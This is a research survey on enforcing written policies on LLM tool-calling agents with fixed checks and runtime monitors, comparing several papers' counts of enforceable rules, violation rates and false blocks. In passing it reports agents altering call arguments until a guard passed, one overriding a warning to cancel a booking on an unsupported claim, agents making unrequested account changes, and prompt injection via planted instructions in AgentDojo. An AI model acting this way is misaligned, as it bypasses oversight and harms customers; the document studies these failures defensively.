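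A deadline doesn't solve this. If the agent must issue the refund within ten steps, the monitor can halt it just before it would violate the rule. The agent then hasn't broken the rule, but the customer still doesn't have the refund. If the deadline is in seconds, halting the agent doesn't even prevent the violation, because time keeps passing.

Monitors with more powers can do better. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can suppress a single action and let the program continue, as a harness does when it refuses a tool call. Others can insert actions of their own, and an edit automaton can do both. By the paper's standard, everything a good monitor lets out must obey the policy, and the monitor must not change the meaning of a run that already obeys it.

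*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that monitors called edit automata can enforce some rules requiring that something good eventually happens. Such a monitor can hold actions back and release them once a missing step has happened. The airline's monitor could hold the message "your refund is on its way" until the refund call has succeeded. It could also issue the refund itself.

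Holding back a message is easier than holding back a tool call, because an agent usually needs the result of a call before it can continue. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about interactive programs, where any delay can change what the program does.

They note that a monitor may lack data it needs to insert an action, such as a password. To issue a refund, the program has to know the amount, the recipient, and that the refund is due. If the last of these depends on something the customer wrote, the program can see the same thing from a customer who is owed money and one who isn't. It must then pay both or neither, so being able to insert actions doesn't remove the original problem.

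*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* measured how well a monitor works when it gives the agent instructions as well as refusing steps. The agent works through a purchasing project while the user requests steps out of order, cancels some and requests others again. The monitor is a program that tracks the project, refuses any step that is cancelled, already done or waiting for another step, and tells the agent what to do at each turn.

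Qwen3-235B, with reasoning switched off, completed 38% of projects without error when it had only the conversation. It completed 84% with the instructions alone and 98% with both instructions and refusals. The refusals could not prevent the agent from leaving out steps, declining to repeat steps when the user ordered it to, or taking allowed steps that nobody had requested.

The same approach did worse on PM-Bench, a test in which the agent has to act when it recognises a cue in free text. There, showing the agent the record worked at least as well as enforcement. For a smaller model with 35 billion parameters, enforcing the program's judgement of the cue gave worse results than giving the agent only the conversation.

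## How much of a written policy can become checks

A programmer can turn a rule into a check only after someone has stated it, so Hong and colleagues first read the instructions given to agents in safety and security benchmarks. They then split three policies into individual requirements and judged whether a fixed program could enforce each one.

### Few benchmarks state checkable rules

Hong and colleagues searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 553 candidates, of which 80 were benchmarks for the safety or security of agents that call tools. They sorted these benchmarks by whether someone with a record of the agent's actions could prove that the agent had complied.

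| What the agent is told | General-purpose agents | Agents with a narrow task | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safety or security | 38 | 11 | 49 (61%) | |
| Vague goals | 14 | 5 | 19 (24%) | Do not fulfil "anything unsafe" |
| General rules that someone could verify | 0 | 5 | 5 (6%) | No help with a trip if the customer has flown any part of it |
| Verifiable rules for one task only | 1 | 1 | 2 (3%) | Ask permission before clicking "Create group" |
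| Unclear from the paper | 2 | 3 | 5 (6%) | |

AgentHarm is in the top row. To score well on it, an agent must refuse to order a forged passport, but the prompt contains no instruction to put safety above the user's request.

Vague goals can't become checks as they stand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that whether data is "sensitive" or an action "harmful" depends on context, and that formal policy languages can't express this dependence. A company could define sensitive data as passport numbers and dates of birth, and a program could then look for those fields. But that definition is a new rule, and someone has to decide what it leaves out.

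All five benchmarks with general rules test agents with a narrow task. Four cover customer service and one covers a voice assistant in a car. An airline that gives its agent 14 tools and one database can list in advance what the agent may do. That is much harder for an agent that browses the web and runs arbitrary commands. Still, only 5 of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a narrow task had general rules. Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to practice, because researchers write the rules they want to test, and a company with real customers may have more.

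### 126 requirements from three policies

Of the five benchmarks with general rules, four cover customer service and one covers cars. Hong and colleagues chose the airline policy from τ²-bench, the most widely used of the four, and the car benchmark, CAR-bench. CAR-bench tests a voice assistant that helps with navigation, checks the weather and operates parts of the vehicle, such as the fog lights. One rule requires the assistant to list the details and get an explicit yes before using any tool whose description starts with "REQUIRES_CONFIRMATION".

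The third policy is for MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks for an assistant that works with electronic medical records, for instance by looking up patients and ordering medication. The benchmark was not designed to test safety and had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had language models write one. GPT-5.2 produced 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools. The researchers prompted it for verifiable rules but didn't mention how anyone would enforce them.

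To cover more hazards, the researchers added an automated form of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that starts from possible harms and derives requirements to prevent them. It produced 5,138 candidate requirements, many of them redundant. The researchers sampled 205, had a model merge these into 77, and drew 20 at random. After they split compound rules and removed duplicates, they had 38, which brought the total to 88. They automated the main steps to keep their own views about enforcement out of the policy, but no medical expert reviewed the result.

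Hong and colleagues counted every sentence in the two policies written by people as a possible requirement. They then excluded statements that only give information, such as that a user's profile contains an email address, and statements about the system rather than the agent's behaviour, such as a ban on storing personal data permanently. In the medical policy, they also excluded rules that the language model had made up and that made no sense with the available tools.

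They labelled each remaining requirement enforceable if one of their six mechanisms, or a combination, could plausibly enforce it, and settled doubtful cases by discussion. The table includes counts from Hong, She and colleagues' *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, an earlier version of the same paper.

| Policy | Statements | Excluded | Requirements in scope | Enforceable | Share |
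|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 120 | 69 | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 0 | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench (synthetic policy) | 88 | 31 | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 226 | 100 | 126 | 93 | 74% |

The 74% depends heavily on the mix of policies. For the two that people wrote, the share is 59 of 69 requirements, or 86%. The synthetic policy has a lower share and supplies nearly half of the requirements, so it lowers the total. Two human-written policies are a small sample, and both come from benchmarks whose designers wanted rules they could score.

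### Why simple checks cover most of them

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) need only API validation, a schema, a fixed confirmation step or a fixed message template. API validation, ordinary code that tests a call before the tool runs, is enough for 61 of them: 34 in the airline policy, 11 in the car policy and 16 in the medical one. The remaining five of the 93, all medical, need temporal logic or information-flow tracking. Even these are not complicated, and Hong and colleagues give the example of blocking every other tool until the user has logged in.

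Simple code can check much of a narrow policy because most of the rules are conditions on one type of action. "At most five passengers" applies to bookings, and "no cancellation after departure" applies to cancellations. The program that receives the agent's call can read the requested action from it and look up the rest in the company's database. It rarely needs the order of earlier events, because the database already holds their result. For example, a flight's status shows whether it has departed.

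"Simple" here describes the code, not the information it needs. Much of what Hong and colleagues call API validation is a state check in the terms used above, so a schema validator alone would cover far fewer rules. The 74% also includes message templates, which don't check tool calls. It therefore covers everything that ordinary software around an agent could enforce, somewhat more than checks on its calls could.

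### Requirements that resisted

The other 33 requirements, 9 from the airline, 1 from the car and 23 from the medical policy, fall into four recurring kinds.

Some policy rules concern the agent's manner. The medical assistant, for example, has to stay neutral and avoid giving medical judgments. A program can search replies for particular phrases, but a language model can hint at a diagnosis without using any of them.

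Other rules forbid invented information. The airline's agent may tell a customer only what the customer or the tools have provided. In a related example from *Sapien* (2026), a paper on a policy engine for agents, a user asks an agent to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice. Fixed code can ensure that the agent reads only that file and sends one email, to Alice's address. It can't determine whether the summary is faithful, so *Sapien* uses a language model for that one check.

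A third group prescribes a procedure. For example, when booking a flight, the airline's agent should first get the customer's details and then the details of the trip. This differs from a rule that the agent must look up a reservation before cancelling it, because a lookup leaves an entry in the log, while a question to the customer leaves only text.

The remaining kind of rule requires common sense. The airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to decide what counts as asking. A customer who writes "This is the third delay this year, so what are you going to do about it?" probably wants compensation but hasn't used the word. Hong and colleagues note that stricter or looser wording can make some of these rules checkable, but the check then enforces a slightly different rule.

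They call their share of enforceable rules a conservative lower bound, since a better programmer might find checks they missed. That is true of the number of rules that have some check. But a check may serve only part of its rule's purpose, and the label "enforceable" doesn't record how much. For example, a customer can click the confirmation button without reading.

### The same airline policy, counted differently

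Kang and colleagues also went through the airline's policy, but their result seemed to be the opposite. They extracted 43 requirements by hand and concluded that a guard that reads only the pending call can't check 29 of them (67%). They labeled each requirement, so we can count how many need each kind of information.

| Part of the policy | The call is enough | A stored record is also needed | The conversation is needed | Total |
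|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Booking | 7 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Changing a booking | 6 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Cancelling | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Refunds and compensation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 19 | 43 |

Four of the 19 rules in the conversation column also need a stored record. Three of the 29 are borderline, and counting them as checkable from the call would lower the 67% to 60%.

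The rule that an agent must get the customer's explicit yes best explains the disagreement. Kang and colleagues are right that a guard limited to seeing calls can't enforce this rule. Hong and colleagues are also right that it can be enforced in a system where a confirmation button records the customer's answer.

Whether the ten rules that need a stored record can become checks depends on what counts as a check. These rules include bans on changing the cabin after part of the trip has been flown, removing checked bags, and changing the number of passengers. Kang and colleagues' call-only guard can't enforce them because it can't look up the reservation, but Hong and colleagues' checks can query the database.

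The main guard that Kang and colleagues tested for comparison can also make lookups. They call it ToolGuard, and *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) introduced it. It compiles a policy document into guard code for each tool. Kang and colleagues describe it as reading only arguments, but they also report that it made 7 to 10 hidden lookups per run on tasks that required a change. With lookups allowed, checks could enforce 24 of the 43 rules (56%).

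That leaves 19 rules that depend on the conversation. Neither paper sorts these by what a programmer could do about them, but the wording of the rules allows a rough division:

| What a fixed program could do | Rules | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Create the missing record or enforce a fixed format | 8 | A login supplies the customer's id (three rules). A button records consent, and a form records the answer about insurance and the reason for cancelling. The software sends the set message after a transfer and counts tool calls per turn. |
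| Check part of the rule | 4 | The conditions for cancelling, the instruction to confirm the facts before compensating, and the two amounts of compensation |
| Nothing reliable | 7 | Ask for the trip details, help find a lost reservation id (two rules), add only the bags the customer wants, give no unsupported information, refuse requests that break the policy, and don't volunteer compensation |

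Adding the first eight to the 24 gives 32 of 43 requirements, or 74%. Including the four partial cases raises the share to 84%, close to the 82% that Hong and colleagues found for the same policy. The match is partly luck, since they counted sentences and got 51 requirements instead of 43. But most of the gap between one-third and four-fifths disappears once a check is allowed to read the database and the software can ask the customer fixed questions.

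Some rules can only partly become checks. Code can verify everything in the four grounds for cancelling except whether the insurance covers the customer's reason. A menu with the options "illness", "weather" and "change of plans" would let the program read the reason, but the program still couldn't check whether it was true.

A login also enforces only part of the rules it helps with. It guarantees that the agent has a valid customer id before it books, but it doesn't check the order in which the agent asks its questions, so Hong and colleagues list that procedure among the rules that are hard to turn into checks. The id matters far more for safety than the order of the questions.

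Some of Kang and colleagues' 14 call-only rules are doubtful too. One bans compensation for any reason other than a cancelled or delayed flight, but the call that issues a voucher contains a customer and an amount, not a reason. Another says that customers may change the cabin without changing flights, which is a permission that no call can break. A third requires a change to keep the original route, and a program has to look up the old reservation to enforce it. This last problem doesn't affect the count of 24, which already allows lookups.

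### A policy written together with its checks

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote the policies and checks in *PROBE* together. Their test environment, SkyAssist, is a mock flight-booking service with eight tools and 20 policies. Each policy has a verifier, a program that checks the record of a run for violations. Sixteen of the 20 verifiers (80%) were fixed programs from the start.

The other four rules require the agent to mention premium options, suggest a return flight where one is plausible, get explicit confirmation before changing anything, and keep internal pricing codes private. The researchers at first used a language model to judge whether the agent followed these rules. Two of them then labelled 208 cases by hand and agreed on all but one. The model's labels matched theirs in only 40% of cases. Of the 159 cases it flagged as violations, 38 were real, a precision of 24%.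 None of its flags for missing confirmation were correct.

Mishra and colleagues therefore replaced the judge with fixed programs for all four rules, using text patterns and comparisons with the database. This raised the number of rules checked by fixed programs from 16 of 20 to all 20. The rules stayed the same, but the researchers changed how much error they would accept, and they acknowledge that the new programs may miss violations that depend on meaning. The judge's poor result comes from one model and one prompt, so it doesn't show that models are generally worse at this than fixed programs.

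A verifier that finds a violation in the record can't necessarily prevent it. Only 7 of the 20 verifiers are triggered by a tool call alone. They cover restricted destinations, missing confirmation, missing information from the customer, malformed arguments, ambiguous requests, the passenger limit and the advance-booking period. Most of the others check what the agent tells the customer. For example, the verifier for the rule that prices must be in US dollars searches the agent's reply for other currencies, and by then no tool call remains to block. The software could hold back the reply, but that would be a check on messages rather than on tool calls.

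SkyAssist also has a fixed verifier for the rule against inventing information, a kind of rule that Hong and colleagues consider unenforceable. It looks for claims about flights, fares and bookings that the tools' output doesn't support. A program can plausibly do this for flight numbers and prices, which have a recognisable form. A sentence like "this airport is usually quiet in the morning" would be harder to check. The two papers seem to differ mainly on how much of a rule a program must cover before the rule counts as checkable.

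The 80% is weak evidence about policies in general, because the researchers chose rules they could score. They also adapted their method to τ-bench, this time taking the rules from the policy the benchmark gives its agent. They wrote ten policies. Eight have fixed verifiers and two use rough heuristics, which is again 80%, but the researchers chose which rules to include here too.

### Rules that could become checks but have not

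Hong and colleagues implemented every rule they had labelled enforceable for the airline and the car, but only 23 of 34 for the medical assistant. Of the other 11, one was already in the benchmark's code, and ten needed medical knowledge the researchers didn't have, such as which dosage units are right for which medication.

| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable in principle | Enforced in code |
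|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 51 | 42 (82%) | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) | 24 (42%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) | 83 (66%) |

The ten missing rules are not hard to program. For example, a check on dosage units looks up the allowed units for each medication in a table, much like the rule that a zip code determines a state. But somebody has to fill in the table, and a wrong entry would either block a correct prescription or let a dangerous one through.

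Checks may also need changes to the tools. In the medical system, six of the eight tools needed extra fields in their calls before the checks had enough information.

Translating a rule can introduce errors even when it requires no special knowledge. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 turn the airline's policy into a checklist for each tool, then compared it with the policy by hand. The checklist contained 34 of the 43 rules exactly and 8 partly. It left out the ban on changing the cabin after part of the trip has been flown, which a few lines of code could enforce. It also gave some travellers three free bags where the policy gives them four. Such errors do less damage in their system because the language model guided by the checklist also reads the full policy. A fixed check with the wrong bag limit would refuse a legitimate booking whenever one of these travellers claimed a fourth free bag.

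Written rules are harder to turn into working checks for general-purpose agents. The benchmarks contain no general rules for these agents, but software projects write such rules in instruction files for coding agents. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected these files from 64 popular projects and split them into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 require, forbid or restrict something the agent does. Language models labeled the statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100.

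| What a program would have to observe | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing it can observe, because the rule concerns reasoning or style of communication | 17% | Always explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one keyword to another when declaring a variable |
| A single command, file access or network connection | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
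| Several events, in order or linked by data | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

On this count, 83% of the rules concern something a program can observe, close to the airline's 82%. But only 26% of those observable rules, or about 22% of all the rules, are specific enough to enforce as written. Another 64% of the observable rules depend on facts about the project. For example, to enforce the rule about running the test suite, a program has to know which command runs it. The remaining 9%, such as a ban on updating software packages "without approval", depend on the current task. The rules about several events are the least complete, with 95% missing such details.

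The airline's policy has less of this problem because it covers one company's bookings, and most of its terms, such as cabin, membership level and insurance, are also fields in the company's database. A project's instruction file may apply to any command the agent can run. Zheng and colleagues' 22% is the share of rules that need no further work, so it is more comparable to the medical assistant's 42% than to Hong and colleagues' 74%. Someone who knows the project could fill in many of the missing details.

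### A share of rules is not a share of harm

If checks can enforce 74% of a policy's rules, they may prevent far more or far less than 74% of the damage. Agents break some rules often and others never, and the damage from a violation can range from nothing to a customer's lost holiday. Agents can also cause harm without breaking any written rule.

Let *c* be 1 for a rule that a check enforces and 0 otherwise, *n* the number of times the agent breaks the rule, and *d* the average damage each time. *U* is the damage from actions that break no written rule. If each check catches every violation of its rule and nothing else, then

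$$\text{share of harm prevented}=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,n_i\,d_i}{\sum_i n_i\,d_i+U}$$

Suppose a policy has ten rules and checks enforce eight of them. Without the checks, the agent would break each of those eight rules once a month, doing $50 of damage each time. It would break each of the other two 20 times a month, doing $90 of damage each time, and do another $1,000 of damage without breaking any rule. The checks cover 80% of the rules but prevent only $400 of the $5,000 in monthly damage, or 8%. If the agent instead broke each checkable rule 20 times and each of the others once, the same checks would prevent 87% of the damage.

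The rules that code can enforce are also spread unevenly across the airline's policy. Kang and colleagues label 20 of the 26 rules on booking and changing flights as checkable from the call and the database alone, but only 4 of the 12 on cancelling, refunds and compensation. A wrong cancellation or voucher is often more expensive than a mistake in booking or changing a flight. Counting rules also gives equal weight to the rule that lists all four grounds for cancelling and the rule that sets the price of an extra bag at $50.

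SkyAssist's severity ratings allow a rough test of whether weighting rules by severity changes the share that can become checks. Mishra and colleagues gave each rule a weight of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The 16 rules that had fixed verifiers from the start make up 80% of the rules and 84% of the total weight. The seven rules triggered by tool calls make up 35% of the rules and 39% of the weight. Weighting by severity alone therefore changes the shares little in this policy.

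How often the agent breaks each rule matters much more. Mishra and colleagues had language models play customers and try to provoke violations. The rules on mentioning premium options, suggesting a return flight and getting confirmation accounted for 77% to 88% of the recorded violations. The first two have the lowest severity rating of the 20 rules. An agent can break them in almost every reply, but it can break the rule on restricted destinations only by trying to book or hold a flight, which rarely happened in the test. The model judge scored all three rules in this test, and many of its flags were wrong, so the exact shares are unreliable. The imbalance would still make a raw count of violations a poor measure of harm.

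Counting rules can also make checks look less useful than they are, because a check can enforce a rule that the policy leaves out. When Kang and colleagues audited their checklist, they marked an item requiring the reservation to belong to the customer as having no basis in the airline's policy, perhaps because the rule had seemed too obvious to write down. That check only has to compare two ids, and it prevents the agent from cancelling a stranger's trip, which is among the worst things it could do.

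## What checks stop in test runs, and what they block by mistake

To measure how often agents break the rules that could become checks, Hong and colleagues ran the airline, car and medical assistants with and without the checks they had written. They used GPT-5 for all three assistants and also tested GPT-4o on the airline tasks. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt, and another language model played the user.

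### Violations with and without checks

In the runs without enforced checks, the researchers left the same checks on in the background. The software recorded each call a check would have refused, but let it through. A run counts as unsafe if it contains at least one such call.

Some checks need a field that the original tool lacks, such as the customer's ID for a cancellation. For these checks, the researchers paused the run, showed the model a version of the tool with that field, and had it choose its call again. If it made the same call, they used the field to run the check, then resumed the original run. If the model couldn't fill in the field, they counted the run as unsafe. In 10% of GPT-5's airline runs, the model didn't repeat its call after several tries, so they left those runs unclassified.

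| Test | Model | Unsafe runs without checks | Tasks solved without checks | Tasks solved with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, 300 ordinary tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical, 50 tasks with a manipulative user | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

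The medical figures are for a version of the benchmark with a separate tool for each type of request. With the original tools, which send raw web requests, 39% of ordinary runs and 78% of runs with a manipulative user were unsafe.

With the checks on, no run in any test was counted as unsafe. This was guaranteed, because the same checks both refuse calls and count violations. Even a check with the wrong baggage limit would give a count of zero, and the count leaves out every requirement that has no check. The car benchmark has its own policy score, which depends partly on a language model's judgment. That score rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with the checks on, so by that measure a few runs still broke the policy.

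The share of tasks solved rose in every comparison. The gain was statistically significant for the car and for the medical assistant with the same tools, but not for the airline, where GPT-4o solved 24 tasks, up from 18, and GPT-5 solved 35, up from 34.

The checks didn't prevent most of GPT-5's failures. The model failed 16 airline tasks without checks and 15 with them, even though 10 of its 50 airline runs without checks broke a rule. With checks, it failed 30% of airline tasks, 28% of car tasks and 33% of medical tasks without making any call that broke an enforced rule. Some of these failures were wrong actions and others were omissions or wrong answers, but Hong and colleagues don't count them separately.

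### Counting violations with a second set of rules

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, avoided the circularity by enforcing one set of rules and counting violations with another. A small language model, gemma-4-26B, translated the τ²-bench policies into candidate rules to enforce, and fixed programs removed the faulty ones, leaving ten for the airline and five for the shop. The researchers then hand-wrote 16 reference rules for the airline and 11 for the shop, and applied them to recordings of the runs to count violations. The same small model served as the agent and the simulated customer.

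| Test | Checks | Calls that change data | Calls that broke a reference rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 250 runs | Off | 353 | 234 | 66% |
| Airline, 250 runs | On | 116 | 3 | 3% |
| Shop, 456 runs | Off | 611 | 188 | 31% |
| Shop, 456 runs | On | 582 | 40 | 7% |

Missing confirmations accounted for 61% of the refusals at the airline and 84% at the shop. The reference rules require a separate confirmation for every change. If one confirmation may cover several changes that the agent announced together, the violation rates without the checks fall to 37% at the airline and 14% at the shop. With the checks, the rates are 3% and 5%.

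The second set of rules reveals gaps that the first set can't. Of the 40 violations left at the shop, 21 broke rules the language model had failed to extract, one on where refunds may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself.

But the two sets are only partly independent. Both block any flight change to a basic economy booking, including cabin-only changes, which the policy allows. Ten of the 234 airline violations are such cabin changes. Both sets also consist of rules that code can check, so neither can detect when a valid reservation id belongs to the wrong trip.

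Yu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full policy and a sample of changes with the preceding conversations, to look for violations outside the reference rules. Of the 100 changes in the sample that the reference rules had accepted, Claude flagged 14 under parts of the policy that the rules don't cover, such as a cancellation for a reason the insurance excludes. The figure is rough because Claude was an unreliable judge. In 77 cases, Claude and the reference rules disagreed about a part of the policy that both covered, and the records showed that Claude had the facts wrong in 30 of them.

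With checks on, the agent failed 131 of the 250 airline runs, and at most three of those failed runs contained a counted violation. It failed 227 of the 456 shop runs, and at most 29 of those contained one. These figures are calculated from the published totals. Many of the runs failed because the agent did too little, so not all of the failures can count as harmful actions.

### Passing a test by doing nothing

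In *NOMOS*, the success rate on airline tasks rose from 39% to 48%, while the number of changes fell by two-thirds. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent and the same ten rules, the success rate rose from 23% to 47%, and changes fell from 413 to 28.

An agent can score high with so few changes because many airline tasks require none. In the version that Kang and colleagues used, the right response in 24 of 50 tasks is to refuse the customer, so an agent that never changed anything could solve up to 48%. If Yu and colleagues used a similar mix of tasks, Llama's guarded score was about what an agent could get by refusing everything.

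So a higher airline score doesn't show that the checks avoid blocking useful work. The shop results are more informative because the shop agent made almost as many changes with the checks as without them. Its success rate went from 52% to 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Wrong actions that break no rule

The best evidence on recall comes from *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, which compares an airline agent's changes with an answer key. A run counts as wrong if the agent made at least one change that isn't in the key, whether the whole action was wrong or just an argument.

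The researchers had a language model translate the airline policy into 16 prohibitions, such as a ban on cancelling a booking that meets none of the four conditions. A program checks each change against these rules and the current database. The researchers also applied the rules to recordings of unguarded runs to count how many would have triggered one.

| Agent | Runs | Runs with a wrong change | Runs that triggered a rule | Share of wrong runs caught |
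|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 54 | 24 | 44% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 200 | 57 | 7 | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 23 | 3 | 13% |

The last column is based on the assumption that every run that triggered a rule was also wrong. On that basis, 56% of the largest model's wrong runs broke no rule, compared with almost 90% for the two smaller models.

With the checks on, the largest model's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and its wrong runs fell from 54 to 35. None of those 35 contained a change that broke a rule. The agent used the right tools with wrong arguments in 14 of them, made extra changes in another 14, and did both in the other 7.

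The checks made no measurable difference for the 35-billion-parameter model. Its success rate went from 73% to 75.5%, and its wrong runs went from 57 to 52 out of 200. This agent rarely attempted anything the policy forbids. Its usual mistake was to put the wrong flight, payment method or passenger details into a change the customer was entitled to.

The results suggest that recall may fall as agents learn to follow policies, because the remaining mistakes are ones that rules can't detect, but three related models are too few to establish this. The results don't imply that small models break fewer rules, since the largest model here is also the oldest and the worst at the task.

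How much the rules catch also depends on the type of task. In older recordings of GPT-4.1-mini, the agent made a wrong change in 29 of 80 runs where it should have refused the customer. The rules would have caught 21 of those 29, or 72%, and would not have stopped anything in the 51 correct runs. Rules about eligibility work best when the customer isn't eligible, because when a change is allowed, the agent's mistakes are in the details of the change.

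Such rules would have caught nothing in the telecom part of the benchmark. Qwen3-235B made changes outside the answer key in 54% of 114 runs, most often by turning on roaming. Nobody had asked for these changes, but the account's state allowed every one. In the shop part, the tools already refuse many ineligible actions, and the extra changes that got through had wrong arguments or affected orders unrelated to the task.

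These figures only approximate recall for harmful actions, because a change can differ from the answer key and still suit the customer. The researchers also counted runs rather than individual actions. None of the live refusals concerned a missing confirmation, the most common reason in *NOMOS*. A confirmation button would catch more runs in which the agent acted without asking.

Most of the gain in success didn't require refusing calls outright. In one version, the program let every call through but added relevant facts from the database, and the rules that already applied, to the tool results. Success rose to 52%, and the agent made four changes that broke a rule, down from 26 without checks. In another version, the program returned a forbidden call with a warning but ran it if the agent repeated it. Success was 49%, and the agent overrode the warning eight times. In one case, a customer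 claimed that a colleague had promised the refund, and the agent cancelled the booking "as a goodwill gesture".

Agents also fail by omitting required actions. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios in areas such as email, finance and customer service. Among the stronger models, 52% to 57% of failures involved a required tool call that the agent never made, so there was no call to check.

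Naik and colleagues built three safeguards that check each proposed call and the agent's plan for invalid arguments, skipped tools and unnecessary calls. The safeguards turned 19.9% of failures into successes, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Although the paper describes them as rule-based, they also have to judge whether a call is relevant or whether the context requires another tool, which fixed code may not be able to do. The 19.9% also doesn't measure how many bad calls the safeguards detected, because the agent may not find the right call after a safeguard detects a bad one.

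### Checks that stop required changes

Kang and colleagues measured how much false blocks reduced success on the airline tasks. They compared ToolGuard, the guard code generated from the policy, with PolicyGuard, their judge that reads the whole conversation, and counted a task as solved only if all four runs succeeded.

| Agent | Guard | Tasks that require a refusal (24) | Tasks that require a change (26) | All tasks (50) |
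|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 75% | 19% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | ToolGuard | 88% | 19% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | PolicyGuard | 100% | 19% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 96% | 50% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 100% | 19% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 100% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 75% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 79% | 12% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 100% | 23% | 60% |

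ToolGuard improved refusals for all three agents. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only one refusal task and lost eight of the 13 change tasks it had solved reliably without ToolGuard. That trade is worthwhile only if preventing one wrongful change matters more than making eight required ones.

ToolGuard refused between 71% and 79% of the changes the agents attempted, and over 90% of its refusals came in tasks where some change was required (calculated from the published counts). Not all of these were false blocks, because even in such a task the agent may try the wrong flight or forget to ask for confirmation. Kang and colleagues labelled calls by the type of task rather than judging each call.

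PolicyGuard also refused many calls in these tasks. With Gemini it refused slightly more than ToolGuard, about 164 compared with 150, yet Gemini solved twice as many change tasks under PolicyGuard as under ToolGuard. When PolicyGuard refuses a call, it tells the agent which step is missing or what to ask next, while ToolGuard returns a fixed error message. Conversations on change tasks grew by about four to six turns under ToolGuard and two to four under PolicyGuard.

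Unhelpful refusals can also make an agent less careful. Without a guard, Claude skipped a lookup before 15% of the changes it made in these tasks, for example by cancelling a reservation without first reading it. This share rose to 36% with ToolGuard and fell to 4% with PolicyGuard. Kang and colleagues think agents under ToolGuard kept changing a call's arguments until it passed.

The comparison is a limited test of structural checks. The researchers designed PolicyGuard themselves, and ToolGuard's results come from a single set of generated code, so they show how much can be lost with a poor set of checks. Better code and error messages might avoid much of the loss, but the code still couldn't read the conversation.

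### Errors in translating the rules

Many false blocks originate when a person or a language model turns a policy into code. The 16 airline rules in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* blocked none of the 49 correct changes in the answer key. When a language model translated the same policy again, using an earlier version of the rule vocabulary, the new rules blocked 10 of the 49, mainly because the model read the limits on basic economy tickets more strictly.

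Yu and colleagues examined such errors in detail and found that 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline had faults that would have stopped them from working properly. At the shop, the instruction to identify the customer first became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified. The rule also blocked the two tools that look up a customer's identity, so no customer could have got past the first step. A fixed program can find this fault by comparing the blocked tools with the tools needed to meet the rule's condition.

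Other errors show up only when the rule is tested on real cases. The telecom policy tells the agent to make sure a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The language model turned this into a ban on sending a request *while* a bill is overdue, which is the only time a request makes sense. The rule was well formed, but on recordings of successful runs it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

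Replaying rules on successful runs is an easy way to find such mistakes before customers do. It can also make a correct refusal look like a mistake, because a run may reach the right result even though the agent broke a rule. In the airline recordings, for example, the rules would have refused 31 of 43 flight changes in successful runs, mostly because the agent had made a second change without getting a second confirmation.

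A block can be correct under the written policy but count as a mistake under the benchmark's answer key. The airline's policy forbids the agent to cancel a trip that the customer has partly flown, but the answer key in one version of the benchmark includes such cancellations. The set of 16 airline rules leaves out the ban for this reason.

### When legitimate work looks like an attack

Flow checks can have serious drawbacks even if the translation is right. Yu and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in data that the agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. The central rule is that an agent may send money, messages or files only to a target that the user has named. Payments may also go to a recipient in the account's history.

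| Setting | Successful attacks, without and with checks | Ordinary tasks solved, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 47%, 0% | 79%, 71% |
| Travel | 10%, 4% | 75%, 70% |
| Office work (email, calendar and files) | 7%, 0% | 88%, 65% |
| Slack (team chat) | 71%, 0% | 90%, 14% |

With the checks on, no attack succeeded in banking, office work or Slack. In travel, 5 of 140 attacks still succeeded, and four of those only required the agent to tell the user something, so there was no tool call to block. But on Slack the checks also blocked most of the legitimate work. A typical request there is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The user hasn't given the link, so the agent has to find it in the chat. An attacker would plant a link in the same place, and the rule blocks both the colleague's link and the attacker's. In banking, users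 mostly pay people they name or have paid before, so the rule seldom blocks what they ask for.

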